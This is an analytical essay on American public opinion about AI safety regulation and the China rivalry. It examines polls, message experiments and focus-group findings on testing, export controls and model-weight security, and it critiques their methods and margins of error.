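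The party figures fit this model. In 2025, 83% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats wanted to ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China, a gap of 27 points. Democrats are 15 points more likely than Republicans to say there is too little AI regulation. Republicans' general dislike of regulating business would also produce this second gap, so the figures don't prove the model.

Fear of AI may also go along with support for its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. Hawkish respondents were more supportive, as the researchers had predicted. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary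 for their own side. In all nine countries, support was lowest for weapons that kill without human control. The survey concerned military uses, not rules for companies, and it can't show that fear of AI caused the support. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that hawks who fear AI will favour restraint.

### The split among Trump's voters

Republicans disagree about whether AI safety should come before beating China. In May 2026, Politico's *Poll* asked people who voted for Trump in 2024 to choose between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

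The question is fairer than most because each option includes its drawback. Even so, the voters most loyal to Trump did not prefer speed, which was his administration's policy. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. "Broad principles" could mean very little in practice, so three-quarters would not necessarily support a testing law. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best.

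The Chicago Council's July 2026 survey covered both China and AI. Kafura reports the answers on China, and El Baz and Bach report those on AI.

| Group | Policy towards China | Too little regulation of AI |
|---|---|---|
| MAGA Republicans | 63% for limiting its power | 40% |
| Other Republicans | 57% for cooperation | 54% |
| Moderate and conservative Democrats | 64% for cooperation | 43% |
| Liberal Democrats | 72% for cooperation | 70% |

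Among Republicans, the more hawkish group is less likely to want more regulation. The 14-point difference is too large to be due to chance. With a sample like the council's 2025 one, a third of it Republican, the margin of error would be between seven and eight points. If hostility to China generally produced support for AI rules, the more hawkish group should be more likely to want them.

The evidence does not show that hostility to China reduces support for rules. Moderate and conservative Democrats are friendlier to China than non-MAGA Republicans, but fewer of them want more regulation. The evidence on age is also mixed. Older people are more hostile to China, and in Fox's May poll they were also the most likely to put the public interest before innovation. But in AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60.

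Trust in Trump is another possible explanation for the Republican split. MAGA voters have more of it almost by definition, and 55% of them told Politico that the administration had done enough to make the United States lead in AI, compared with 43% of his other voters. They may be repeating his position on AI, or they may trust him to handle the risks without new laws. But most MAGA Republicans still favour limiting China's power while Trump seeks better relations, so they don't take every view from him. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare Republicans who share an opinion of Trump but differ on China, and neither Politico nor the Chicago Council published that comparison.

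Advocates may not need an argument about China to persuade non-MAGA Trump voters, most of whom chose safety even when told that China might develop AI faster. Such an argument might sway MAGA voters, who were evenly divided, but it could sway them in either direction.

### What the argument might cost elsewhere

None of these surveys measured how many Democrats or younger voters a China argument drives away, but they do show why it might lose some. Only 14% of Democrats see China as an enemy, and most already want more AI regulation, so the argument gives them a reason most don't share for rules they tend to support anyway. They could ignore that reason and still support the rules, but they might also see the rules as part of Trump's China policy or suspect that the real purpose is an arms race.

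In National Security Action's research, 70% of voters overall worried more about tensions growing into direct conflict than about the United States failing to stand up to China. The group also tested criticisms of Trump, and one about alienating allies did better than one about making the country less competitive against China. This suggests that competition with China is not the most persuasive theme for his critics, but because both messages attacked Trump, the result is weak evidence of how Republicans would respond to an argument for AI safety.

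Younger voters are even less likely to see China as a threat. In March 2026, a quarter of Generation Z said China was no threat at all, compared with 4% of baby boomers. Generation Z also split 49% to 46% in favour of banning high-tech sales to China, while about 80% of boomers support a ban. People under 30 already worry more than older people about the pace of AI, so the China argument adds little to their concern.

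Whether it is worth losing some Democratic support to gain Republican support depends on whose support the advocate needs. If the parties are the same size, gaining six points among Republicans and losing six among Democrats leaves national support unchanged. A Republican senator worried about a primary might still find the measure easier to vote for, while a Democrat in the same position might find it harder.

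A randomized message test could measure how much Democratic support the China argument loses. Half the respondents would read that a testing law protects the public, and half would read that the same law protects American AI from Chinese spies. Each version would need about 770 Democratic readers for a five-point drop in their support to exceed the margin of error. Most national polls include fewer Democrats than that in total.

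## What happens to people's views when they hear an argument about China?

Both sides of the AI debate try to connect voters' existing opinions of China to AI policy, arguing that the United States must stay ahead, that a race could end in war, or that Beijing would break any agreement. Few experiments have tested whether hearing such an argument changes people's minds. In a randomized message test in 2018, three arguments about an arms race had small effects or none. In a before-and-after test in 2024, voters in both parties moved a long way towards supporting faster development, but the pollsters had no comparison group.

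### Three articles about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the 2018 test at GovAI, an AI governance research group that was then part of the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 who matched the adult population in gender, age, race and education (GovAI, 2019). Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out impressive-looking comparisons after seeing the data.

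All 2,000 people first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter, chosen at random, read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles, which appear in full in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*.

The stay-ahead article described calls from military and technology leaders for much more spending on AI. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The war-risk article described how both countries might rush out military AI they could not fully control, leading to automated escalation with cyber and nuclear weapons. It closed with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity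 article repeated the paragraph about escalation word for word but closed with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and his view that researchers could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

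| Article | Readers | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Stay ahead | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk article had a clear effect, and only on military investment. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* puts the drop in agreement at 27%, which sounds enormous next to the table. In GovAI's *Executive summary*, however, Zhang and Dafoe write that the article "slightly decreases" support. Both descriptions are correct, because the 27% refers to an average score. Zhang and Dafoe gave 2 points for "strongly agree", 1 for "somewhat agree", 0 for a neutral answer, and −1 and −2 for the two kinds of disagreement. People who did not know got the average of everyone else. On this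 scale, the published answers give an average of about 0.614 for people who read no article and 0.446 for those who read about the risk of war, and

(0.614 − 0.446) ÷ 0.614 ≈ 0.27.

The percentage is large mainly because the starting average is close to zero. If the researchers had scored the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The share of people who agreed with more military investment fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

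Even this modest effect is uncertain. The difference of 0.17 is only a little larger than the margin of error, which is about 0.14 before weighting. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing three articles on two statements. If none of the articles had any effect, at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% significance test up to 30% of the time.

People who read the common-humanity article saw the same paragraph about nuclear escalation, but their support for military investment did not fall. Perhaps a warning about world war is more relevant to military spending than a warning about civilization, or Musk persuaded people in 2018, or Hawking's hopeful ending reassured readers. So the experiment doesn't show that the risk of an arms race is a persuasive argument in general.

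### Why the call to stay ahead did nothing

The stay-ahead article did not increase support for military investment. Average support was slightly lower among its readers than among people who read no article, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Both groups had just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment measured what a longer argument adds once people have heard about the race. The result does not show that Americans were indifferent to competition with China.

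Many respondents also seem to have had a high opinion of Chinese AI already. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese AI research. About 53% rated China's as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for America's. These people may not have learned much from a leaked memo about China's progress. Voters in 2026 have heard far more about the race, so they might learn even less from one more speech about it.

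People's support for investing more in military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 would mean that stronger support for investment always went with weaker support for cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that many people did not see the policies as alternatives. A person can want both a stronger military and an arms-control agreement, or think that the first helps to secure the second.

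But a correlation near zero can also occur when two large groups of respondents offset each other. Some respondents may have seen a real choice and agreed with only one statement, which lowers the correlation. Others may agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, which raises it.

Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29% of those who agreed with cooperation agreed with military investment too. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation. Nearly half of all respondents agreed with investment, so if the two opinions were unrelated, nearly half of those who favoured cooperation should have too. One of the two figures probably measures something slightly different from what the description suggests.

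The correlation was −0.12 among people who read the war-risk article and −0.06 among people who read no article, according to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*. Zhang and Dafoe take the difference as a sign that the article made people more likely to see a conflict between the two policies. That is possible, but with about 500 people in each group, a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

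The experiment is even less informative about the parties. The sample included 470 Republicans, counting people who lean Republican, or about 118 for each version. A comparison between two groups this small has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Zhang and Dafoe did not report the articles' effects by party. They also ran the experiment more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and they asked about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies. Their experiment is still valuable because they assigned people to versions at random, which most later work on this question did not do.

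### How 14 points moved in 2024

The test for Newt Gingrich's group was about limits on AI itself. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online in May 2024, and the results appear in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*. The voters answered four questions:

1. Do you prefer policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, or policies that put limits on its development?
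2. Slowing AI development in the United States could make China and the Chinese Communist Party the world leader. Which is the greater risk to Americans' safety: rapid development at home or China becoming the leader?
3. How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI?
4. *Now*, do you prefer development as quickly as possible, or limits?

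At first, 66% of the voters polled wanted limits on AI, 19% wanted development as quickly as possible, and 15% didn't know. They were then asked which was the greater risk, and 43% chose Chinese leadership while 36% chose rapid development at home. Next, 74% said they did not trust the Communist Party at all to keep an agreement. When the pollster repeated the opening question, 50% wanted limits, 33% wanted speed, and 17% didn't know. The lead for limits had shrunk from 47 points to 17.

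The sponsor described this as 14% of Americans changing their opinion in favour of rapid development. But 14 points is the net change, and more people must have changed their answers. The share favouring limits fell by 16 points, so at least about 16% left that position, and the number would be higher if some voters moved in the opposite direction.

The charts show a similar shift in both parties and a much larger difference between generations.

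| Group | As quickly as possible, before → after | Limits, before → after | China the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% | 43% |
| Republicans | 19% → 35% | 66% → 50% | 47% |
| Democrats | 24% → 36% | 64% → 50% | 37% |
| Independents | 14% → 26% | 67% → 51% | 45% |
| Generation Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% | 23% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% | 49% |

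Support for speed rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. With roughly 740 Republicans and 720 Democrats in the sample, that four-point gap could be chance. If it is real, the argument may work equally well on voters worried about China in both parties, with more of those voters among Republicans. In each party, the gain for speed was about a third of the share who had just called China the greater risk (16 points compared with 47% for Republicans, and 12 points compared with 37% for Democrats). The published figures can't confirm this explanation, because they don't show whether the same people named China and then switched to speed.

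After the China questions, half of each party still wanted limits and just over a third wanted speed. The race argument can apparently move Democrats as well as Republicans, even Democrats who start with a milder view of China, when a pollster says that caution would let China lead.

### What else could have moved them

The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations for the 14-point shift. The final question begins with "Now", which strongly suggests that a new answer would be reasonable, and people who have just called Chinese leadership the greater risk may feel obliged to answer consistently with that.

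Carelessness is a less likely explanation. People who answer at random would do so both times, so roughly as many should switch in one direction as in the other. The age pattern also suggests that the questions' content mattered. If voters had moved only because the pollster asked twice, Generation Z should have moved too, but its support for speed rose by just one point. Generation Z voters were also the least worried about China and the most likely to trust the Communist Party to keep an agreement. However, the Generation Z sample was small, and its support for speed was already higher than any other group's.

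The wording of the questions favoured speed. The pollsters stated as fact that slowing down could give China the lead, without asking whether respondents believed this or how much of a slowdown it would take. The question about trust then weakened the obvious alternative, an agreement under which both countries would slow down. Respondents heard nothing comparable about the dangers of AI. Nor did they hear that some limits would delay development very little, or that a limit could include guarding American models against Chinese theft. The 14 points therefore show roughly how much effect the race argument can have when people hear no counterargument.

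The pollsters also didn't define "limits". A voter might have first thought of limits on AI in schools, then of limits on the most powerful models after two questions about world leadership. That voter could choose limits the first time and speed the second time without changing their mind about either policy.

McLaughlin & Associates could have run a better test with the same number of respondents by asking a random half about limits before mentioning China and the other half only afterwards. Each person would have answered the policy question once, with no earlier answer to revise. With 1,000 voters in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 4 points overall and 7 points among Republicans, small enough to detect a shift like the one in the survey. A third group could have heard the China argument and a reply to it before answering.

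America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the survey, had a political reason to run it. It warned that the White House's nonbinding 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" might inspire laws restricting AI, and that such laws might let China take the lead. Its advice to readers was still restrained, and noted that rapid development remained a minority position. In April 2026, Swartz reported majority support for stricter rules on a question that raised the same possible loss of the lead, which is consistent with that advice.

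Any of several differences between the two tests might explain why voters moved so far in 2024 when the stay-ahead article had no effect in 2018. In 2018 everyone had read about an arms race before giving any opinion, whereas the voters in 2024 first answered with no mention of China. The 2018 respondents could also support both military investment and cooperation, while the 2024 survey made people choose between speed and limits. And reading an article is more passive than answering two questions about China, which requires people to take a position. The lack of a comparison group in 2024 might also explain the contrast.

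### Few randomized tests since

No large randomized study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a competitive argument about AI governance with a cooperative one and reported the effects on Republicans and Democrats. Related experiments have tested other audiences, varied something else, or measured something other than support for a policy.

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on politicians themselves. In late 2021, the researchers emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to invite them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, some offered expert information, and some only described the organization behind the invitation. Their theme was either economic and technological competition or the ethical and social effects of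 AI. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, compared with the plain description. These are relative increases, so a rise from 3% to 4% of offices would count as a 33% increase. Competition and ethics attracted equal interest, regardless of party. An advocate who wants a Republican state legislator to open an email apparently gains nothing by writing about China instead of a wrongful arrest. But a click shows interest rather than agreement, and a legislator who opposes AI rules may be just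 as curious about the Chinese threat as one who supports them.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the policies instead of the arguments. In its conjoint experiment, people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged hypothetical policies whose features were combined at random. The features included whether rules put safety or innovation first and whether they were national or international. People who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

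So international cooperation neither attracts nor repels the average American. That average may hide a disagreement, because people in the study who favoured working with other countries, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were more supportive of international rules. If Democrats hold such attitudes more often than Republicans, a cooperative proposal could gain support among Democrats and lose it among Republicans without changing the national figure. International rules also don't necessarily involve a deal with China, though distrust of China doesn't rule out support for one. In dial tests described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

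A frightening scenario may make cooperation seem more likely, according to a small pilot. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a chat group for readers of the online forum LessWrong estimated the chances of various agreements between the United States and China over the next hundred years. About half of them first imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China because a Chinese AI was rapidly improving itself and would soon control China's military. Their average estimates were five to nine percentage points higher than the others'. For example, they gave a robust mutual pause in AI development a 19% chance, compared with 13% in the other group. Yet 38% of those who read the scenario authorized the attack. The participants were also unusually interested in AI, and the pilot measured whether they expected the countries to cooperate, not whether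 they wanted them to.

In a registered survey experiment with what appears to be a Chinese sample, Cheng (2026) found that signals of a foreign technological threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Cheng argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign technology and to support innovation at home. If Americans react similarly, a warning about Chinese AI might increase their support for American AI companies rather than for rules that bind them. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured feelings about a product.

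Other message tests don't compare competition with China to cooperation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms close to everyday life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern about AI than human extinction does. So campaigners have better evidence on whether to talk about extinction or jobs than on whether to present China as a rival or a partner.

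### After a week, and after a reply

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's reactions immediately. Research on other political subjects shows that such reactions can fade quickly. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw worked with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize where and when its television advertisements ran. The advertisements raised support for Perry considerably, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week.

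GovAI suggested that future tests use newspaper opinion pieces, citing *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018). The paper found that people who had read a single piece were still closer to its author's position a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts, as they did in the Gingrich survey. A full argument about China and AI might therefore have a more lasting effect than a slogan. If half of the 2024 shift had faded, limits would again have led by about 32 points.

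In politics, people also hear the other side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) showed people arguments about whether to limit urban growth and whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. When people saw equally strong arguments from both sides together, the effects largely cancelled out. A weak argument did not cancel a strong one, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

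The order of arguments matters when time passes between them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that most people gave more weight to the last message they heard because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message and formed an opinion straight away were more likely to keep that opinion. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and two days later Trump replied that only China would benefit. For most Republicans, Trump's reply was the more recent argument, and it came from the leader of their own party. Tests that don't name the speaker can't measure the advantage of coming from a party leader. For example, voters read anonymous quotations about AI for the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*.

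Opponents of safety rules can raise China even if advocates don't. Advocates might prefer to avoid the subject, since most voters want limits before anyone brings it up. But if opponents raise it and advocates don't respond, voters are in much the same position as the respondents in the 2024 survey, who heard only one side. A reply could win some voters back, but Chong and Druckman's results suggest it would have to be about as convincing as the original argument.

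## Do safety measures gain support when presented as defence against foreign threats?

Advocates can answer the race argument by citing foreign threats as the reason for a particular safety measure. Most Republicans support several measures presented this way, but there is little sign that mentioning the foreign threat increases their support. In June 2026, 65% of Republicans supported government tests for national-security risks, and 66% supported a safety review whose backers compared AI with other products that could affect public safety. Limits on chip sales to China, however, appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats.

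### Testing before release

Both June figures come from the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, described in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute wants more caution in AI development, but for most of its proposals it gave respondents one argument in favour and one against. The results by party are in the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

| Measure | Argument for it, or alternative to it | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Margin on the gap |
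|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models | For: catches national-security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | 65% | 56% | R +9 | 9.8 |
| Formal safety review | For: other products that could affect public safety get checks too | 66% | 64% | R +2 | 9.6 |
| Companies must test their models | For: prevents large-scale harm and stops adversaries exploiting unsafe American technology | 72% | 72% | 0 | 9.0 |
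| Government safety review | Alternative: no new reviews, help American companies stay ahead | 62% | 74% | D +12 | 9.3 |
| Formal review like that for new drugs | Alternative: rely mostly on companies' own tests | 64% | 76% | D +12 | 9.2 |
| Cybersecurity rules for AI companies | For: keeps foreign governments from getting American AI technology | 71% | 65% | R +6 | 9.4 |
| Export controls on AI | For: stops adversaries using American technology against the country | 72% | 61% | R +11 | 9.4 |

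The margins in the last column allow for the precision lost through weighting. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of error of 3.1 points. The institute reports 4.2 points, which is 1.36 times as large and equals the margin for a random sample of only about 544 people. In the question on national-security tests, 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats answered, so the margin on the gap between them is

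1.36 × 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 339 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 362) ≈ 0.098,

or 9.8 points. The nine-point gap is therefore within the margin, although it would have exceeded the 7.2 points that apply without weighting. When the alternative was to help American companies stay ahead, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to choose safety review, and this gap does exceed its margin of 9.3 points. The calculation assumes that weighting costs both parties the same precision. It also treats volunteers from online panels as a random sample, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

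The same people answered both questions, so the change in each party's answers can be compared. Democratic support rose by 18 points, from 56% for national-security tests to 74% for safety review over staying ahead. Republican support fell by three points, but 62% still favoured review despite a direct appeal to help American companies stay ahead. The parties therefore moved 21 points relative to each other, well above the margin of about 13.5 points that would apply if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. This suggests that the wording mattered, but mostly to Democrats.

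That comparison can't isolate the effect of a security argument, because both questions listed cyberattacks and bioweapons among the risks. The question on formal safety review is a better comparison, since its supporters' argument was about public safety and did not mention national security. Republicans were about equally likely to support either version, while Democrats were eight points less likely to support the national-security one. On these figures, switching from the public-safety argument to the national-security one would have gained an advocate nothing among Republicans and might have lost some Democrats.

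But the measures also differed. In one question, government experts would run the tests, and critics warned of too much government influence over private companies. In the question about a bill in Congress, companies would run the tests, and supporters said this would stop adversaries from exploiting American technology. The bill had the support of 71% of all voters, compared with 59% for the government-run national-security tests, which were the least popular of the eight versions of federal oversight in the survey. Perhaps voters like a foreign-threat argument better when the government is less involved in the testing.

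A randomized message test would have shown whether presenting safety measures as defence against foreign threats raises support for them. The AI Policy Institute writes that it used split samples for several subjects, which normally means showing each version of a question to a different random group. But the crosstabs show about 1,007 answers to every question, so everyone seems to have answered every version, and their earlier answers may have influenced their later ones.

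The institute calls the differences between the parties "negligible" and says the widest is the 11-point gap on export controls, but its crosstabs show wider ones, including the two 12-point gaps in the table. When the only choices were no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. Support varied more by age than by party. The bill on company testing had the support of 46% of voters under 35 and 83% of those aged 65 and over. For cybersecurity rules against foreign governments, the figures were 53% and 79%.

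### The president's position in June

When the institute ran its survey, Republicans could support testing without disagreeing with Trump. In its question on formal safety review, the institute told them that some White House officials were considering an executive order to create one. In May, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, presented a poll of Republican voters as evidence that they agreed with the president on safeguards.

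This party cue may have raised Republican support, but the June survey shows no clear sign of it. Republicans were most favourable to the testing bill in Congress, and the question about that bill did not mention the White House. Some of them may still have known from the news that the administration was considering tests.

The cue may have influenced Democrats instead. If the crosstabs follow the order of the interview, respondents rated Trump immediately before the question on national-security tests, and 85% of Democrats had a very unfavourable view of him. They then read that "the federal government", which he leads, had been working with AI companies on testing. Some Democrats may have opposed the tests because they did not trust his administration to run them. But Democrats were more supportive of the formal review, even though that question named the White House, so dislike of Trump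 can't be the whole explanation.

Sixteen days after Trump's "hoax" post in September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, at least 53% of Republicans agreed, even if everyone in the remaining 14% was a Republican. The result doesn't show whether Republican support had fallen since June, because the two polls asked different questions.

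### Chips

Party cues explain support for export controls less well. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips, which are used for AI, to approved customers in China. Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America'* reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, attacked the decision. Six months later, Republicans were still 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI, although Democrats should have become the stronger supporters if voters were following their leaders. Many voters may not have heard of the H200 decision, but the Republicans who supported controls were not repeating Trump's position.

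The gap also predates Trump's second term. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, according to TIME.

The institute asked about three bills on chips in a separate poll of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026) show more support among Republicans for each of them:

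- The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of exports of advanced chips to "countries of concern", had the support of 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats.
- The Chip Security Act, which would make exporters add checks and report signs that chips were going to banned countries or users, had 68% and 57%.
- The MATCH Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to the American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, had 77% and 59%.

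The gaps on the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act exceed their margins of error, which are about nine points. The nine-point gap on the OVERWATCH Act is borderline. Only the MATCH Act question named China, and it had both the highest Republican support and the widest gap. Naming China may have attracted Republicans, but the MATCH Act is also the only one of the three bills that puts new burdens mainly on foreign companies. None of the three questions included an argument against its bill.

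The parties were much closer when the question was about enemies in general. In the same poll, 69% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats prioritised keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies" over faster innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), the institute's director, Daniel Colson, says voters "consistently place security first" when it competes with commercial innovation. But the choice was easy because the question presented innovation as a way to get new products, whereas opponents of regulation present it as a way to stay ahead of the same enemies.

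American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, presented both sides' arguments more fairly. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 people in early May. Respondents read that selling chips might let American companies lead the Chinese market, and that a ban would preserve the American lead. They could also choose to sell only older chips. Among Republicans, 67% supported a complete ban, as did 50% of Democrats.

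The survey asked everyone who opposed at least some sales which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, while 17% chose the race for AI leadership and 18% chose China's record of taking American companies' technology and then pushing them out. Among people who would still sell older chips, 26% chose the danger of AI, 18% the race and 29% the loss of technology. Few people in either group, then, found the race most convincing. The argument most popular with supporters of a ban combined fear of the technology with fear of the Chinese government, which is close to what many safety advocates believe. But respondents chose an argument after choosing a policy, so it may be a reason they like rather than the one that persuaded them.

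Other polls show how much support depends on the question. Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2025), about 73% agreed with restricting chip sales to China, including 40% who agreed strongly. The question began with a statement that China relied on American-designed chips. It described a restriction as a way to prevent China from developing advanced AI, and included no reason to keep selling. Respondents had also just answered several questions about Chinese and other foreign threats.

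The *2025 Annual Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025) found 65% support for strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. When people had to choose, 55% gave priority to stopping China's military from developing advanced AI and 36% to letting American companies sell their products overseas. Neither result is broken down by party, but the 55% is probably a better guide to how limits would fare in a debate, because an opponent would mention the lost sales.

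The defence survey also shows that rivalry with China can be a reason to use more AI. At first, 27% of respondents thought integrating AI further into the American military was a good idea. This rose to 38% after they heard that experts thought it could provide an advantage over China. Their opinions did not change when they then heard that existing policy keeps humans in authority over AI systems. The survey had no comparison group, so some of the 11-point rise may have come from asking the question twice.

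### Stolen model weights

Security for model weights seems well suited to being presented as protection, because it guards against theft. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on relations with China that stealing weights, training methods or chips could help China's own industry and weaken American markets and influence. The US government has also accused Chinese companies of copying American AI through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, cites a White House memorandum from April 2026 that describes such copying on an industrial scale, mainly by entities based in China. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value through distillation. A voter who hears that "China is stealing our AI" may have either problem in mind.

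The question closest to weight theft in the June 2026 poll was about requiring AI companies to have strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from getting "proprietary AI technology", though it didn't mention weights. Supporters said this would protect American innovation and national security, while critics warned of costs and delays. The measure had the support of 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, a gap within the margin of error.

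In an earlier poll that named China, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked people in January 2025 whether they agreed more with supporters of cybersecurity requirements, who wanted to protect AI systems from "foreign adversaries like China", or with opponents, who called the requirements burdensome. The supporters' position was favoured by 64% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats. The China argument evidently didn't stop most Democrats from supporting the requirements, but everyone read it, so the poll can't show whether it raised or lowered support.

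Two other polls asked more directly about theft but offer little evidence of whether the argument wins support. In the 2024 poll for TIME, a majority of voters worried that China would steal AI companies' most powerful models, and a majority wanted stricter security at those companies. The article gives neither the percentages nor the wording, and people can worry about theft without supporting a rule because of it. In the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 48% disagreed and 30% agreed that Joe Biden had done enough about China's theft of and access to advanced American technology. Many of those answers probably reflect what people thought of Biden.

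No poll or message test appears to have measured whether telling people that spies could copy a model's weights raises their support for security rules. Voters in National Security Action's research gave high priority to stopping Chinese spying and theft, which suggests that the argument could do well. But American Compass found that even among people who wanted to sell China no chips at all, fewer than one in five considered China's record of taking technology the most convincing argument.

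### What moved conservatives in the dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They listened to scripts about the risks of AI and then to proposals for what the government should do:

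- have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks
- require companies to report incidents of concern
- require a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighten export controls on AI chips
- let states pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- give citizens more say over data centres

Conservatives were more worried than liberals about China and other countries getting chips and using them against the United States, which matches the polls. But only one of the six measures depended mainly on a foreign threat, and in the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about an AI catastrophe.

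Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea because they distrust bureaucracy. They accepted government action "grudgingly" and preferred to hear exactly what it would be. This suggests that proposing a specific measure may help as much as citing a foreign threat. "Companies must report serious accidents" describes a limited duty, while "stronger AI regulation" could mean a new agency with hundreds of rules. Liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

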